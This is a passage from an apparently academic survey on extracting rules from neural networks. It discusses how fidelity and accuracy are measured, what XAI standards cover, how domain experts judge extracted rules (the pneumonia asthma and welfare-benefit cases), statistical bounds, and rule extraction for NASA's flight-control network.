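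The results apply to modified versions of the methods. Vilone and Longo replaced ChiMerge, which REFNE uses to divide continuous inputs into ranges, with a procedure that takes less computation. They also limited TREPAN's trees to a size of 15 to save time, and no tree gave more than nine rules. This limit helps TREPAN on the two metrics for size and probably lowers its fidelity. They chose REFNE's threshold because it gave rules on the other 14 datasets without producing too many on most of them, and they did no further tuning. A different threshold or size limit could change the rankings.

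### What researchers would have to agree on

Craven and Shavlik (1999) argued in *Rule Extraction* that the technology had made less impact than it should have after nearly a decade of active research. They expected its impact to grow if researchers addressed several commonly overlooked issues. They did not call for a formal standard, but experiments since then show at least five matters researchers would have to agree on to set one.

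One obstacle to a standard is the language of the rules. Wurm points out that interval rules are a special case of oblique rules, which are in turn a special case of M-of-N rules if their conditions can be weighted sums. A standard that allowed the most general form would cover the others, but a method could then pack a complicated formula into one condition and report a single rule. NeuroLinear already does something similar. Counting every number and variable in a rule would be fairer than counting rules, though a reader may still find five simple conditions easier to understand than one weighted sum.

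Researchers also have not agreed on which cases to test. The rash rule in the section on queries matched the network on 75% of artificial patients but only 50% of real ones. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples, while Craven and Shavlik used examples the programs had not been given. In the comparison on 15 datasets, Vilone and Longo added artificial examples of the rarer classes to the networks' training data. This stops a network from ignoring a rare class, but the training data no longer have the same class proportions as the real cases.

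Scores also depend on how a study treats cases that no rule covers. On data about a bank's marketing campaign, REFNE extracted nine rules that cover 1.02% of the customers. Their accuracy and fidelity are also 1.02%, so the rules are correct and agree with the network on practically every customer they cover. The fidelity is this low because Vilone and Longo count the other customers as disagreements. Leaving those customers out would raise it to almost 100%, and Lal and Mithal's convention of answering "no" for uncovered inputs would give yet another figure.

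The metrics and their weights are harder to agree on, because the weights depend on what a user wants and can't be derived from the data. If a user subtracts one percentage point of fidelity for every 100 rules, C4.5Rule-PANE scores 97.9 − 11.5 = 86.4 on the Adult data and TREPAN scores 90.0 − 0.1 = 89.9. If the user subtracts one point for every 1,000 rules, C4.5Rule-PANE scores higher, 96.8 to 90.0. The order changes at about one point per 143 rules.

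Software matters because different programs can share a method's name. Craven and Shavlik put the software for TREPAN online with their 1996 paper, but Lal and Mithal tested a simplified version that generates no queries, and the comparison on 15 datasets used a version that limits tree size. The three sets of results therefore come from three different programs.

Finally, papers don't always report enough to reconstruct a score. In a dataset on whether a room is occupied, TREPAN's two rules cover every case, predict only one of the two classes and have an accuracy of 99.3%, so 99.3% of the cases must belong to that class. But RxREN's single rule also predicts one class and covers 98% of the same cases, and its accuracy is 75.5%. These figures can't all be right as reported. TREPAN's tree may have also predicted the other class and the count of classes may have left it out. The printed formula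 for robustness also conflicts with the results. It averages the change in the predictions, so it gives 0 when nothing changes, but the results treat 1 as perfect.

### One word with several meanings

Even a standard that only named the criteria would have to define them. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, following Andrews and colleagues, use "consistency" to mean how much the rules' predictions agree across training sessions, while Wurm calls a rule set "consistent" if its rules do not contradict each other.

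Rules can be stable across training sessions without being free of contradictions, and vice versa. Suppose a method returns the same two rules for the majority network after every training session: "if at least two inputs are on, answer yes" and "if x₃ = 0, answer no". The rules are stable, but they contradict each other at (1, 1, 0). Another method might return "answer yes exactly when x₁ = 1" after one session and "answer yes exactly when x₂ = 1" after the next. Neither rule set contains a contradiction, yet they disagree on four of the eight inputs. Someone building a logic program needs rules without contradictions, while a researcher looking for regularities in data cares more about stability. A paper that reports "high consistency" without defining it could mislead either of them.

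According to Wurm's preprint, earlier papers use "fidelity" and "completeness" for properties of whole rule sets, but often mean agreement with the training data rather than with the network. Wurm therefore uses the terms "consistent" and "exhaustive" instead. An exhaustive rule set determines the output for every possible input. This is much stricter than completeness in Vilone and Longo's comparison, where a rule set needs to cover only the cases in the data.

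The meaning of "fuzzy rule" also varies. Wurm reads such rules as statements about direction, such as "raising x₁ never lowers y", so that they are true or false rather than true to a degree. This example is true of the majority network, but a reader can't learn from it how high x₁ must be for the answer to become "yes".

### What the formal standards cover

Standards bodies have begun to address explanations of AI systems in general. The most detailed document is Technical Specification (TS) 6254, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). A Technical Specification has a lower status than a full International Standard.

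TS 6254 gives a list of rules as an example of a "global" explanation, one that describes how a model generally arrives at its predictions. It defines "behavioural accuracy", a term close to fidelity, as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions, but gives no formula, test cases or minimum score. The term also adds to the confusion over terminology, because "accuracy" in rule extraction means agreement with the correct answer.

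ISO/IEC use "rationale" for the information on which a system bases its decisions, and "justification" for information sufficient to choose a decision, whether or not it influenced the system. Rules from a pedagogical method are justifications, because the method does not examine how the network reaches its answers. In the infection example, "if the temperature is above 38 °C, answer yes" is sufficient for every real patient, although the network also uses the reading in Fahrenheit. Rules derived from the weights come closer to a rationale, provided that pruning has not changed the network.

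ISO/IEC also accept that some explanations can put ease of understanding before faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A loan applicant, for instance, may get more use from an explanation focused on what they can change, while a developer looking for a fault needs to know about the system itself. The specification includes guidance on evaluating explanations, but its stated scope is to describe methods and advise on where each applies. ISO/IEC call the list of methods non-exhaustive and acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field.

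The engineering association IEEE (2024) approved IEEE 2894, a guide to explainable AI, in February 2024. It covers definitions, types of method and their applications, and how to evaluate performance. An abstract for IEEE's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* mentions "measurable solutions" for evaluating systems on accuracy, privacy and security. These topics apply to explainable systems in general, and IEEE guides give advice rather than set requirements.

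Another IEEE project, P2976, is meant to produce requirements. It began in February 2021 as IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), authorised until the end of 2025. In November 2025 the association approved a new authorisation, for IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The planned standard would state what a method or system must satisfy to count as partially, fully or strongly explainable. The 2021 plan also included XML schemas, which specify the structure of data files and might have helped programs exchange explanations, but the new description doesn't mention them. The project is still in development, so it does not yet provide a test for rule sets.

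The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) proposed four principles in its report IR 8312. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its explanations should be understandable to individual users, and they should correctly reflect the process that generated the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident. The third of these principles, which NIST calls "explanation accuracy", is stricter than fidelity, because a rule set can match every answer a network gives even if the network reaches those answers in a different way. The report does not set a procedure for extracting rules.

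Two European standards bodies, Danish Standards and Britain's BSI, have adopted the international text under its original title, as *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) and *PD ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025). Adopting its guidance does not add a method for scoring rules.

Going by their stated scope, none of these documents prescribes how to extract rules or sets a minimum score for the extracted rules. A company that follows the documents could still use either TREPAN's nine rules for the Adult data or C4.5Rule-PANE's 1,152.

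### One standard or several tests?

A common standard would help because readers cannot learn much from results they cannot compare. The review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues covers 89 papers, and anyone choosing among their methods has to work out whether each paper used real or artificial test cases and how it handled cases that no rule covered. Without a standard, researchers can also pick the metrics on which their own method looks best. The yearly contest in neural-network verification makes results comparable by having all programs work on the same problems under the same scoring.

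In that contest, everyone can agree on what a correct result is, because a property of a network either holds or doesn't. Rule extraction lacks this advantage, because how good a rule set is depends on its purpose. Zhou's two aims lead to opposite choices between rule sets A and C, and no weighting of fidelity and accuracy would suit both. In the draft of the NIST report, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that different users need different types of explanation. A standard with a single overall score would favour some users over others without making that clear. It might also encourage researchers to tune their methods to the score.

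This is a strong argument against common weights and pass marks, but a weak one against common definitions and reporting. A doctor and a programmer may want different rule sets, but both need to know how uncovered cases were counted. For a yes/no network, a small table would serve both. It would split the test cases into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong, and count how often the rules agree with the network, disagree or give no answer in each group. From these six numbers, a reader can calculate fidelity, accuracy, coverage and the share of errors the rules copy. Adding the total number of conditions, a description of the test cases and the exact software version would resolve most of the problems described above. Measuring stability would still require several training runs, which take more time but don't require agreement on weights.

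Wurm recently proposed replacing part of the scoring with proof. Wurm's ideal rule set has four properties: its rules are always true of the network, they determine the output for every input, they are few and short, and an efficient algorithm can find them. The list omits agreement with the correct answers and stability across training sessions, so it suits someone who wants to understand one particular network, which is Zhou's second aim.

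Checking the rules formally would remove the dispute over test cases, because a proof covers every input that meets a rule's condition. It would also expose an empty rule set, since such a set determines no outputs. The main drawback is the computation required. Checking even a single rule can be very hard, as explained in the section on exact rules, and Wurm shows that for ReLU networks, deciding whether a rule set is exhaustive and free of contradictions is at least as hard.

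A proof is also a stricter test than many users need. In the majority network, the rule "if x₁ ≥ 0.7 and x₂ ≥ 0.7, then y > 0.5" is false for 1 in 540 of the inputs it covers, so it fails the check, as would a rule that is false half the time. This strictness may be right for a safety requirement, because a single exception can cause an accident. A researcher who wants a short summary of the network would still need a fidelity score to tell the two rules apart.

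## What domain experts can judge from extracted rules

Fidelity scores and proofs compare a rule with the network. A doctor, lawyer or loan officer who reads the same rule can help to answer other questions:

- Is the rule understandable? If so, the expert can apply it to a case and get the right conclusion from it.
- Does it agree with current knowledge?
- Is it true of the world?

An expert can judge whether an extracted rule agrees with current knowledge by reading it. A task is the best test of whether the expert understands the rule, and data are the best test of whether it is true. None of these checks shows whether the rule correctly describes the network, which requires querying the network or proving that the rule holds for it.

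### What "reasonable" shows

Early reports of what experts thought of extracted rules give little detail. Baron says that doctors called Gallant's rules "reasonable", but not how many doctors there were or how many rules they read. He mentions similar systems for fields such as management decisions but found no further results for them. He adds that the quality of a rule base is hard to measure.

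"Reasonable" means that the rules agree with what the doctors already believe. The doctors' approval is stronger evidence that a rule is true if they rarely approve false ones. Suppose that half of 100 rules are true, and that the doctors approve 90% of the true rules and 60% of the false ones, because a false rule can still sound medically plausible. They then approve 45 true rules and 30 false ones, so only 60% of the approved rules are true. If they approved just 10% of the false rules, 90% of the approved rules would be true. Developers could estimate how often doctors approve false rules by including some that they know to be false.

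### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known case of a rule that exposed a fault, from a mid-1990s project on pneumonia. The project aimed to predict each patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

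The project also tried a program that learns rules directly from patient records. One of the rules it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This contradicts medical knowledge, but the pattern was real in the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to keep people with asthma out of hospital would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

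The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule because the networks had trained on similar data, but nobody extracted the rule from a network. The inference is plausible, since the logistic regression model had learned the same pattern. Someone could have tested it by giving a network pairs of patient records that differed only in whether the patient had asthma.

The researchers knew how to repair the networks, for instance by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected them because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also receive more aggressive treatment, and a network might then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for the planned trial because they could correct its weight for asthma by hand.

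Later work suggests that their caution was justified. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care is again the reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the network had probably learned those patterns. A doctor who read the rules could therefore have found the asthma problem and missed the others.

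Whether the asthma rule is "true of the world" depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022) considers a model with such patterns good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to predict what happens to patients under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

### A legal benefit with known conditions

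In medicine, nobody has a complete list of the correct rules. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this problem by inventing a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A person qualifies only if all six conditions hold:

- The person is at least 60 (women) or 65 (men).
- The person has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
- The person is the patient's spouse.
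- The person is not absent from the UK.
- The person's capital is no more than £3,000.
- The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

He generated 2,400 training cases with 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones. Half of the cases met all six conditions. The other half consisted of six equal groups, each designed to fail a particular condition. Their other values were random, so most of these cases failed several conditions. Networks with one, two and three hidden layers classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases correctly.

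Bench-Capon then examined individual conditions. To test age, he created cases that met the other five conditions and varied the age from 0 to 100 for each sex. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to "qualifies" even for very low ages. The network with three hidden layers responded to age, but its age limits were far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. All three networks treated the distance condition as if it were always met.

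They could do so well because a case that fails one condition usually fails another too. Suppose that a network checks k of the six conditions and assumes that the rest hold. If a random case fails any given condition half the time, the number of the 1,200 ineligible cases it gets wrong is

1,200 · (6 − k)/6 · (1/2)ᵏ

A network that checked four of the six conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would make 25 errors in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of 99.0%. To remove this shortcut, Bench-Capon made test cases in which every ineligible person failed exactly one condition. The networks' accuracy dropped to between 72% and 77%. Checking only those four conditions would still give 83%, so the networks had not fully learned the four either.

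He also retrained the networks on such single-failure cases. The network with three hidden layers did not learn the task. The network with one hidden layer improved from 72.25% to 97.91% on single-failure cases, but its accuracy on the original test cases stayed at 99.25%, so the original test did not measure how much better it had learned the conditions. After retraining, the graph for age showed the correct five-year difference between men and women, although both limits were still 15 years too low.

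### The replication and Dutch tort law

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software, running each version 50 times. They also built a separate test set of 40,000 cases for each of the two difficult conditions. Every case in these sets meets the other five conditions, so a network can do well only if it has learned the condition being tested. The table shows the average accuracy of networks with one hidden layer. "Mixed" cases are like Bench-Capon's original ones, in which an ineligible person can fail several conditions.

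| Training cases | Mixed test | Single-failure test | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Always answering "qualifies" would score 42.5% on the test for age and 50% on the test for distance. The kind of training case mattered more than the number, since the networks learned both conditions better from 2,400 single-failure cases than from 50,000 mixed ones.

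Even the 99.8% in the third row is no evidence that the networks learned all six conditions. With the value ranges used here, a random case meets the contribution condition with a probability of 6/32 and the capital condition with a probability of about 0.3. It meets the spouse and absence conditions half the time each. The probability of meeting all four is

6/32 · 0.3 · 0.5 · 0.5 ≈ 0.014

One sixth of the mixed test cases are designed to fail on age or distance. A network that checked only the other four conditions would get just 1.4% of those cases wrong, and would also score 99.8% overall.

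The networks could learn the difficult conditions when high accuracy required it. In a simplified version of the benefit, with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant features, they scored about 98% or better on both. In the full problem, they could reach high accuracy without learning them.

Real training data could resemble either kind. Bench-Capon suggests that people with no chance of a benefit rarely apply, so real claims may fail on just one or two conditions. He concedes that this assumes claimants have some understanding of the conditions. Steging and colleagues later regarded the mixed cases as more realistic, because the researchers control less of how the values are distributed. In a field where nobody knows the conditions, it would be hard to tell which kind of data one has.

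Steging and colleagues also used a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must repair damage caused by a wrongful act. They described each case by ten yes/no features, which gives 1,024 possible cases, 112 of them with a duty to repair. Networks with one or two hidden layers classified every case correctly after training on 5,000 examples drawn from all the possible cases. After training on 500 examples, which covered about 35% of the possible cases, they still scored 98% to 99% on the general test.

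One requirement is that the act can be imputed to the person. The test set for this requirement has 128 cases, and in 16 of them the act cannot be imputed. The networks trained on 500 examples scored 91% to 94% on this set, but always answering "duty to repair" would score 87.5%. On those 16 cases, the networks with three hidden layers had an average output of 0.875, when the correct value is 0. The accuracy figures suggest errors in about half to three quarters of the 16 cases, somewhat fewer than the average output suggests, but either result means the networks had largely failed to learn the requirement.

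### Why known conditions are a stronger test than approval

Neither study extracted a full rule set from its networks. But suppose a faithful method had produced rules containing only the four conditions about contributions, marriage, absence and capital. A lawyer reviewing them one by one could approve them all, because the law requires each of them. The rules would still be faulty because they omit other conditions. A lawyer with the text of the law at hand would probably notice the omissions, but a researcher studying a poorly understood disease would have no such text to check.

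When researchers know the correct conditions in advance, they can count both the conditions a network missed and those it got wrong. They can also generate as many test cases for each condition as they need. A domain expert can judge only the rules they read, and judges them against their own beliefs, which may also be mistaken.

Results for an invented benefit may not carry over to real problems. The benefit's limits are unusually sharp, although Bench-Capon found much the same in experiments where he blurred them. The tests also require knowledge that many users of rule extraction lack. Bench-Capon concluded that examining a network can help to evaluate an expert's hypotheses but is less useful for forming them. He had tried to find the relevant features by running a network in reverse, from the answer to the inputs. This method found most of them but missed distance and patient type, which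 matter only in combination, and it ranked two irrelevant features above sex.

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied two newer methods to the same benefit: SHAP, which uses Shapley values to estimate how much each feature contributes to an answer, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's answers around one case. For the network trained on 2,400 mixed cases, SHAP left sex and patient type out of the 20 most influential features, which revealed part of the problem. For the network trained on 50,000 mixed cases, SHAP ranked distance and patient type highly, although that network scored only 64.4% on the condition that combines them. An expert reading that ranking would have seen the right features but no sign that the network used them wrongly.

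In another study they cite, lawyers assessed SHAP and LIME explanations for a system that classifies legal texts. The lawyers gave the two methods similar grades and said they looked forward to more explainable systems. These grades show what lawyers find useful, but the benefit experiment shows that an explanation can look helpful without revealing a serious fault.

### Understanding, plausibility and trust

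Credit scoring is a natural use for extracted rules, since lenders often have to explain their decisions. *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2001) compared four extraction methods on three real credit datasets. NeuroRule, NeuroLinear and TREPAN produced concise rule sets or trees that predicted well. In a later article, Setiono, Baesens and colleagues also analysed three real credit datasets and described the lack of explanations as a major drawback of using networks for decisions.

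The 2001 paper proposes presenting the rules as a decision table, which lists combinations of conditions with the answer for each. Some faults are easier to see in this form. For example, the rules "if at least two inputs are on, answer yes" and "if x₃ = 0, answer no" for the majority network contradict each other. In a table with a row for each input, the row for (1, 1, 0) would contain both answers, and the row for (0, 0, 1) would contain none. The accuracy of the paper's rules suggests that a bank could use them to make predictions, but whether loan officers understand them has to be tested with people.

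In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked 51 business students to answer questions using decision tables, binary decision trees, if-then rules and oblique rules. The students answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, which they also found the easiest to use. This is better evidence of understanding than a count of rules, but the participants were not loan officers, and people can apply a rule correctly even when it is false.

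People sometimes find longer rules more plausible than shorter ones. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, collected about 3,000 judgements from crowdworkers who compared rules. They found no strong preference for short rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. They relate this to biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. An extra condition can make a rule sound better informed even when it adds nothing, but it can also remove exceptions, so preferring a longer rule is not always a mistake.

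A plausible rule set can hide which features a model uses. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied a bail decision model that relied on race and gender. They constructed explanations that matched its answers closely but mentioned other, more acceptable features. Participants with a background in law were much more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations than after seeing ones that revealed its use of race and gender. The misleading explanations could have high fidelity because features correlated with race can reproduce many of the same answers. The participants could use their legal knowledge to judge which features are acceptable in a bail decision, but not to detect which ones this model used.

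### What to do with a surprising rule

A rule that contradicts expert opinion may be the most valuable result of an extraction, or it may be a mistake. The contradiction has four possible explanations, and a different check helps to identify each.

| Explanation | What has happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction error | The network doesn't follow the rule | Run the network on inputs that meet the rule's condition, or try to prove the rule |
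| Network error | The network follows the rule, but real cases don't | Compare the rule with cases not used in training |
| Data artefact | The recorded cases follow the rule because of how people selected, treated or recorded them | Investigate how the data came about, and test the rule on data collected differently |
| Discovery | The rule holds for a reason that experts did not know | Test it on new cases or in an experiment designed to rule out other causes |

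Extraction errors are worth checking for first, because querying the network takes little compute and no expert. Towell and Shavlik warn that extracted rules can omit parts of a network's behaviour or include behaviour it doesn't have, usually because many weak links add up. Suppose the majority network had ten more inputs, each with a weight of −0.3. A method that dropped these weak links would still return the 2-of-3 rule. But with two main inputs and all ten weak ones on, the sum is 8 − 3 − 6 = −1, so a single query would show that the network outputs "no" where the rule gives "yes".

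If the network does follow the rule, the next step is to see whether real cases do. This takes enough cases. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, 10.86% of patients died. Suppose a rule predicts survival for a small group, and all five patients in the group survived. If the group had the average risk, this would still happen with a probability of

0.8914⁵ ≈ 0.56

The probability would fall below 5% only with 27 patients and no deaths, and an analyst who examines many surprising rules should ask for more patients than that. With too few cases, the analyst can't tell whether the rule is true.

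A rule that passes this check may still be an artefact, because test cases from the same hospitals usually have the same flaws as the training cases. The asthma rule would have passed. To see that it was an artefact, someone had to know or find out that these patients went straight to intensive care. Experts contribute most here because they know how patients reach a hospital and what the entries in a record mean.

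The pneumonia data also contain an artefact that comes from how values were recorded rather than from treatment. Most patients have a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement normally between 10 and 20. The zero means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal, and the model of Caruana and colleagues associates it with lower risk. A rule such as "if blood urea nitrogen is below 5, the risk is low" could therefore be true of both a network and the records, but a doctor would find it absurd until someone explained what the zero meant. Heart rate has the same problem, with 91% of patients recorded as 0 and none between 40 and 120.

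A rule that passes these checks may be a discovery, but it still needs independent evidence. Data from a hospital with different admission practices could help, because a pattern caused by one hospital's practices should weaken or disappear there. An experiment would be more convincing but is not always possible. To measure directly how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma who stay at home, doctors would have to withhold hospital care from some of them. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to get unbiased data is usually unethical.

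## Whether extracted rules justify confidence in the network

Suppose that a rule set agrees closely with a network and that experts find nothing wrong with any of its rules. It is tempting to conclude that the network can be trusted. The argument runs as follows:

1. The rules match the network.
2. The rules are right about the world.
3. Therefore the network is right about the world.

If both premises hold without exception, the conclusion follows. In practice each holds for most inputs but not all, and the exceptions weaken the conclusion.

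### How the errors add up

Suppose that someone measures fidelity and the accuracy of the rules on the same test inputs. On any input where the rules are correct and the network agrees with them, the network is correct too. It can therefore be wrong only where the rules are wrong or where the two disagree:

network's error rate ≤ rules' error rate + (1 − fidelity)

The same reasoning works with the rules and the network exchanged, so

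|accuracy of the network − accuracy of the rules| ≤ 1 − fidelity

If the extracted rules have a fidelity of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, the network's accuracy lies between 0.85 and 0.95. Both extremes are possible for a yes/no question. Among 100 patients, the rules are wrong about 10 and disagree with the network about 5. If the rules are right about all 5, the network is wrong about those 5 and about the 10 that the rules get wrong, which makes 15 errors. If the rules are wrong about all 5, the network is right about them and shares only the rules' other 5 errors.

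The bound holds only if both accuracies are measured on the same inputs. Elsarrar (2019), in *Rule Extraction and Insertion*, trained networks to predict forest fires in a Portuguese park and extracted rules from them. One network, which used only the day of the week and the amount of rain, was 81.5% accurate, and its rules were 65.7% accurate. On the same inputs, this gap would mean a fidelity of at most 84%. But the percentages correspond to 106 of 130 cases and 44 of 67, so Elsarrar probably scored the rules only on the cases they covered, which would make the 84% limit invalid.

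Even where the bound applies, it is a roundabout way to assess a network. Measuring the rules' accuracy requires the correct answers for the test inputs. With those answers, one can measure the network's accuracy directly on the same inputs, without an uncertainty of five percentage points either way. Rules justify additional confidence in the network only if they provide something that this test does not.

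Extracted rules can justify confidence in the network when we know the rules are accurate from knowledge of the subject instead of from data. If a lawyer knows that a rule set states the law correctly, the rules are 100% accurate, and the network's accuracy equals their fidelity to it. Measuring fidelity doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the lawyer could compare the rules with the network on as many invented cases as needed. However, someone who already has a complete and correct rule set rarely needs the network.

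The bound is also weak for small groups. If a group makes up a share g of the inputs, the rules and the network can disagree on as much as (1 − fidelity)/g of it, up to 100%. With a fidelity of 95%, they could disagree on half of the patients in a group that makes up 10% of all patients, and on every patient in a group that makes up 5%.

### What a test without disagreements shows

Fidelity on a sample is only an estimate of fidelity on all the inputs the network will receive. Let p be the probability that the rules and the network disagree on a randomly drawn input. The probability of seeing no disagreement in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit for p:

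p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the extracted rules agree with the network on all 3,000 test inputs, the upper limit on their true rate of disagreement is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no disagreements in a test of this size would be less than 5%. A single disagreement would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million inputs with no disagreements.

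The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent and that nobody used them to extract or adjust the rules. Sensor readings taken 50 times a second give 3,000 inputs in one minute of flight, but nearly all of them describe the same situation, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 readings from separate flights.

Rare cases can escape even a proper sample. Suppose that one input in 10,000 comes from an aircraft with a jammed rudder, and that the rules and the network disagree on every such input. A sample of 3,000 would contain none of them with a probability of

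0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The limit of 0.1% would still be correct, because the overall rate of disagreement is only 0.01%. But the rules would be useless for predicting what the network does when the rudder jams. Engineers can test 3,000 jammed-rudder cases separately in a simulator if they have thought of this failure.

The limit also stops applying when the inputs change. In the infection example from the section on queries, the rule "yes if the temperature is above 38 °C, otherwise no" matches the network on every real patient, so it would pass a test on 3,000 of them. If the Fahrenheit thermometer breaks and always indicates no fever, the network answers "yes" only for patients who have both a fever and a rash. Its answer then differs from the rule's for everyone with a fever and no rash, a quarter of all patients, although neither the network nor the rule has changed.

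A proof that a rule holds for the network avoids this weakness, but it gives no evidence that the rule is true of patients or aircraft.

### Rules for a flight-control network

Engineers in the United States studied extracted rules as evidence that a network in NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System could be trusted. A failure of the network could cause a crash. Phelan reported for Flightglobal that the system was meant to help pilots make a controlled landing in a damaged aircraft, and that the project team evaluated parts of it in flight on a modified F-15B.

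According to NASA, the first version had four main components: a network trained in advance, a program that estimates the aircraft's characteristics from flight data, a network that learns in flight, and a control algorithm. The networks estimate stability and control derivatives, which describe how the forces and turning moments on the aircraft change with its motion or its control surfaces. The pre-trained network provides baseline values, and the other network learns how these values change, for instance when an actuator that moves a control surface fails.

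The learning network is a dynamic cell structure. Each of its units stores a point in the space of possible inputs, and each new input goes to the unit with the closest point. The inputs closest to one unit form that unit's cell. When the network learns, the closest unit moves part of the way towards the new input:

change in position = ε · (input − position)

Here ε sets how far it moves. Neighbouring units move too, and the network can add new units.

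Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, extract one interval rule from each cell:

1. They record which unit is closest to each training input.
2. For each unit, they find the smallest and largest value of every input variable among its training inputs. These ranges form the condition.
3. The conclusion is the unit's class or, for continuous outputs, a range for each output.

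The first test used the Iris data, which contain four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. The rules and the networks agreed on 82% of the flowers in five-fold cross-validation, so their accuracies could differ by up to 18 percentage points.

Boxes fit the cells poorly. With units at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the border between the two cells is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which the sides of a box cannot match. Each box also extends only as far as the training inputs in its cell, so a new flower can fall outside every box. Elsarrar notes that boxes can also overlap or reach into a neighbouring cell.

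A second, geometric method captures the structure of a trained network completely. Elsarrar reports that its rules agree with the network 100% of the time and can replace it as a fixed program, but that people cannot easily understand them. Exact agreement is plausible for this kind of classifier because the border between any two cells is a linear condition on the inputs. If agreement is exact, the accuracy bound allows no difference in accuracy between the rules and the network. But an expert who cannot understand the rules cannot judge whether they are right about the world, so the second premise of the argument has no more support than before.

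For the flight-control task, Darrah and colleagues used data from an F-15 simulator with seven input variables and 26 outputs, divided among five networks. Three of their rules contain these ranges, among others:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (Mach number) | 0.739–0.774 | 0.774–0.789 | 0.785–0.818 |
| Altitude | 20,271–21,234 | 19,860–20,264 | 19,206–19,999 |
| Angle of attack | 2.15–2.46 | 1.83–2.14 | 1.25–1.83 |
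| Conclusion: one pitching derivative | 0.346–0.409 | 0.406–0.478 | 0.274–0.405 |

None of the three rules covers an altitude of 20,268, although the network gives an output there. Darrah and colleagues report no agreement figure for the flight data. They planned to measure how much of the input space the rules cover and how far the boxes' edges are from the cells' true borders.

### What the rules were meant to add

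The engineers wanted the rules for verification and validation, the process of checking that software meets its requirements and suits its purpose. Testing a network on data similar to its training data is usually adequate, but Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, consider it insufficient for safety-critical systems. Extracted rules were one possible addition. Darrah and colleagues propose several uses for them:

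- **Checking ranges.** An engineer compares the ranges in the rules with those in the requirements. Speed and altitude should never be zero in flight, for example, so a rule whose range includes zero needs investigation.
- **Checking unwritten requirements.** The derivatives should change smoothly as the aircraft moves from one flight condition to another. An engineer can look for jumps between the conclusions of neighbouring rules.
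- **Finding cases for simulation.** A simulated failure can make the network learn from inputs outside the expected range. The rules may show which regions need more tests.
- **Formal checking.** A program called a model checker could compare the rules with the requirements.

These uses direct an engineer to particular conditions, including some that an ordinary test set might miss, rather than relying on a single accuracy figure. They therefore provide the kind of additional evidence needed for the argument.

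The simple interval rules are not reliable enough for all of these tasks. Darrah and colleagues worry that units starting at zero could create cells outside the permitted flight conditions. The rules would not reveal a misplaced unit that attracted only valid inputs, because their limits come from the training inputs in each cell, not from the unit's position. Checking the unit's stored position would be more direct. A derivative could also jump from 0.35 to 0.40 within cell 1 without leaving the range stated in the rule's conclusion, so the rule would not reveal the jump. If a model checker found that these rules meet a requirement, the network could still violate it wherever the network disagrees with the rules.

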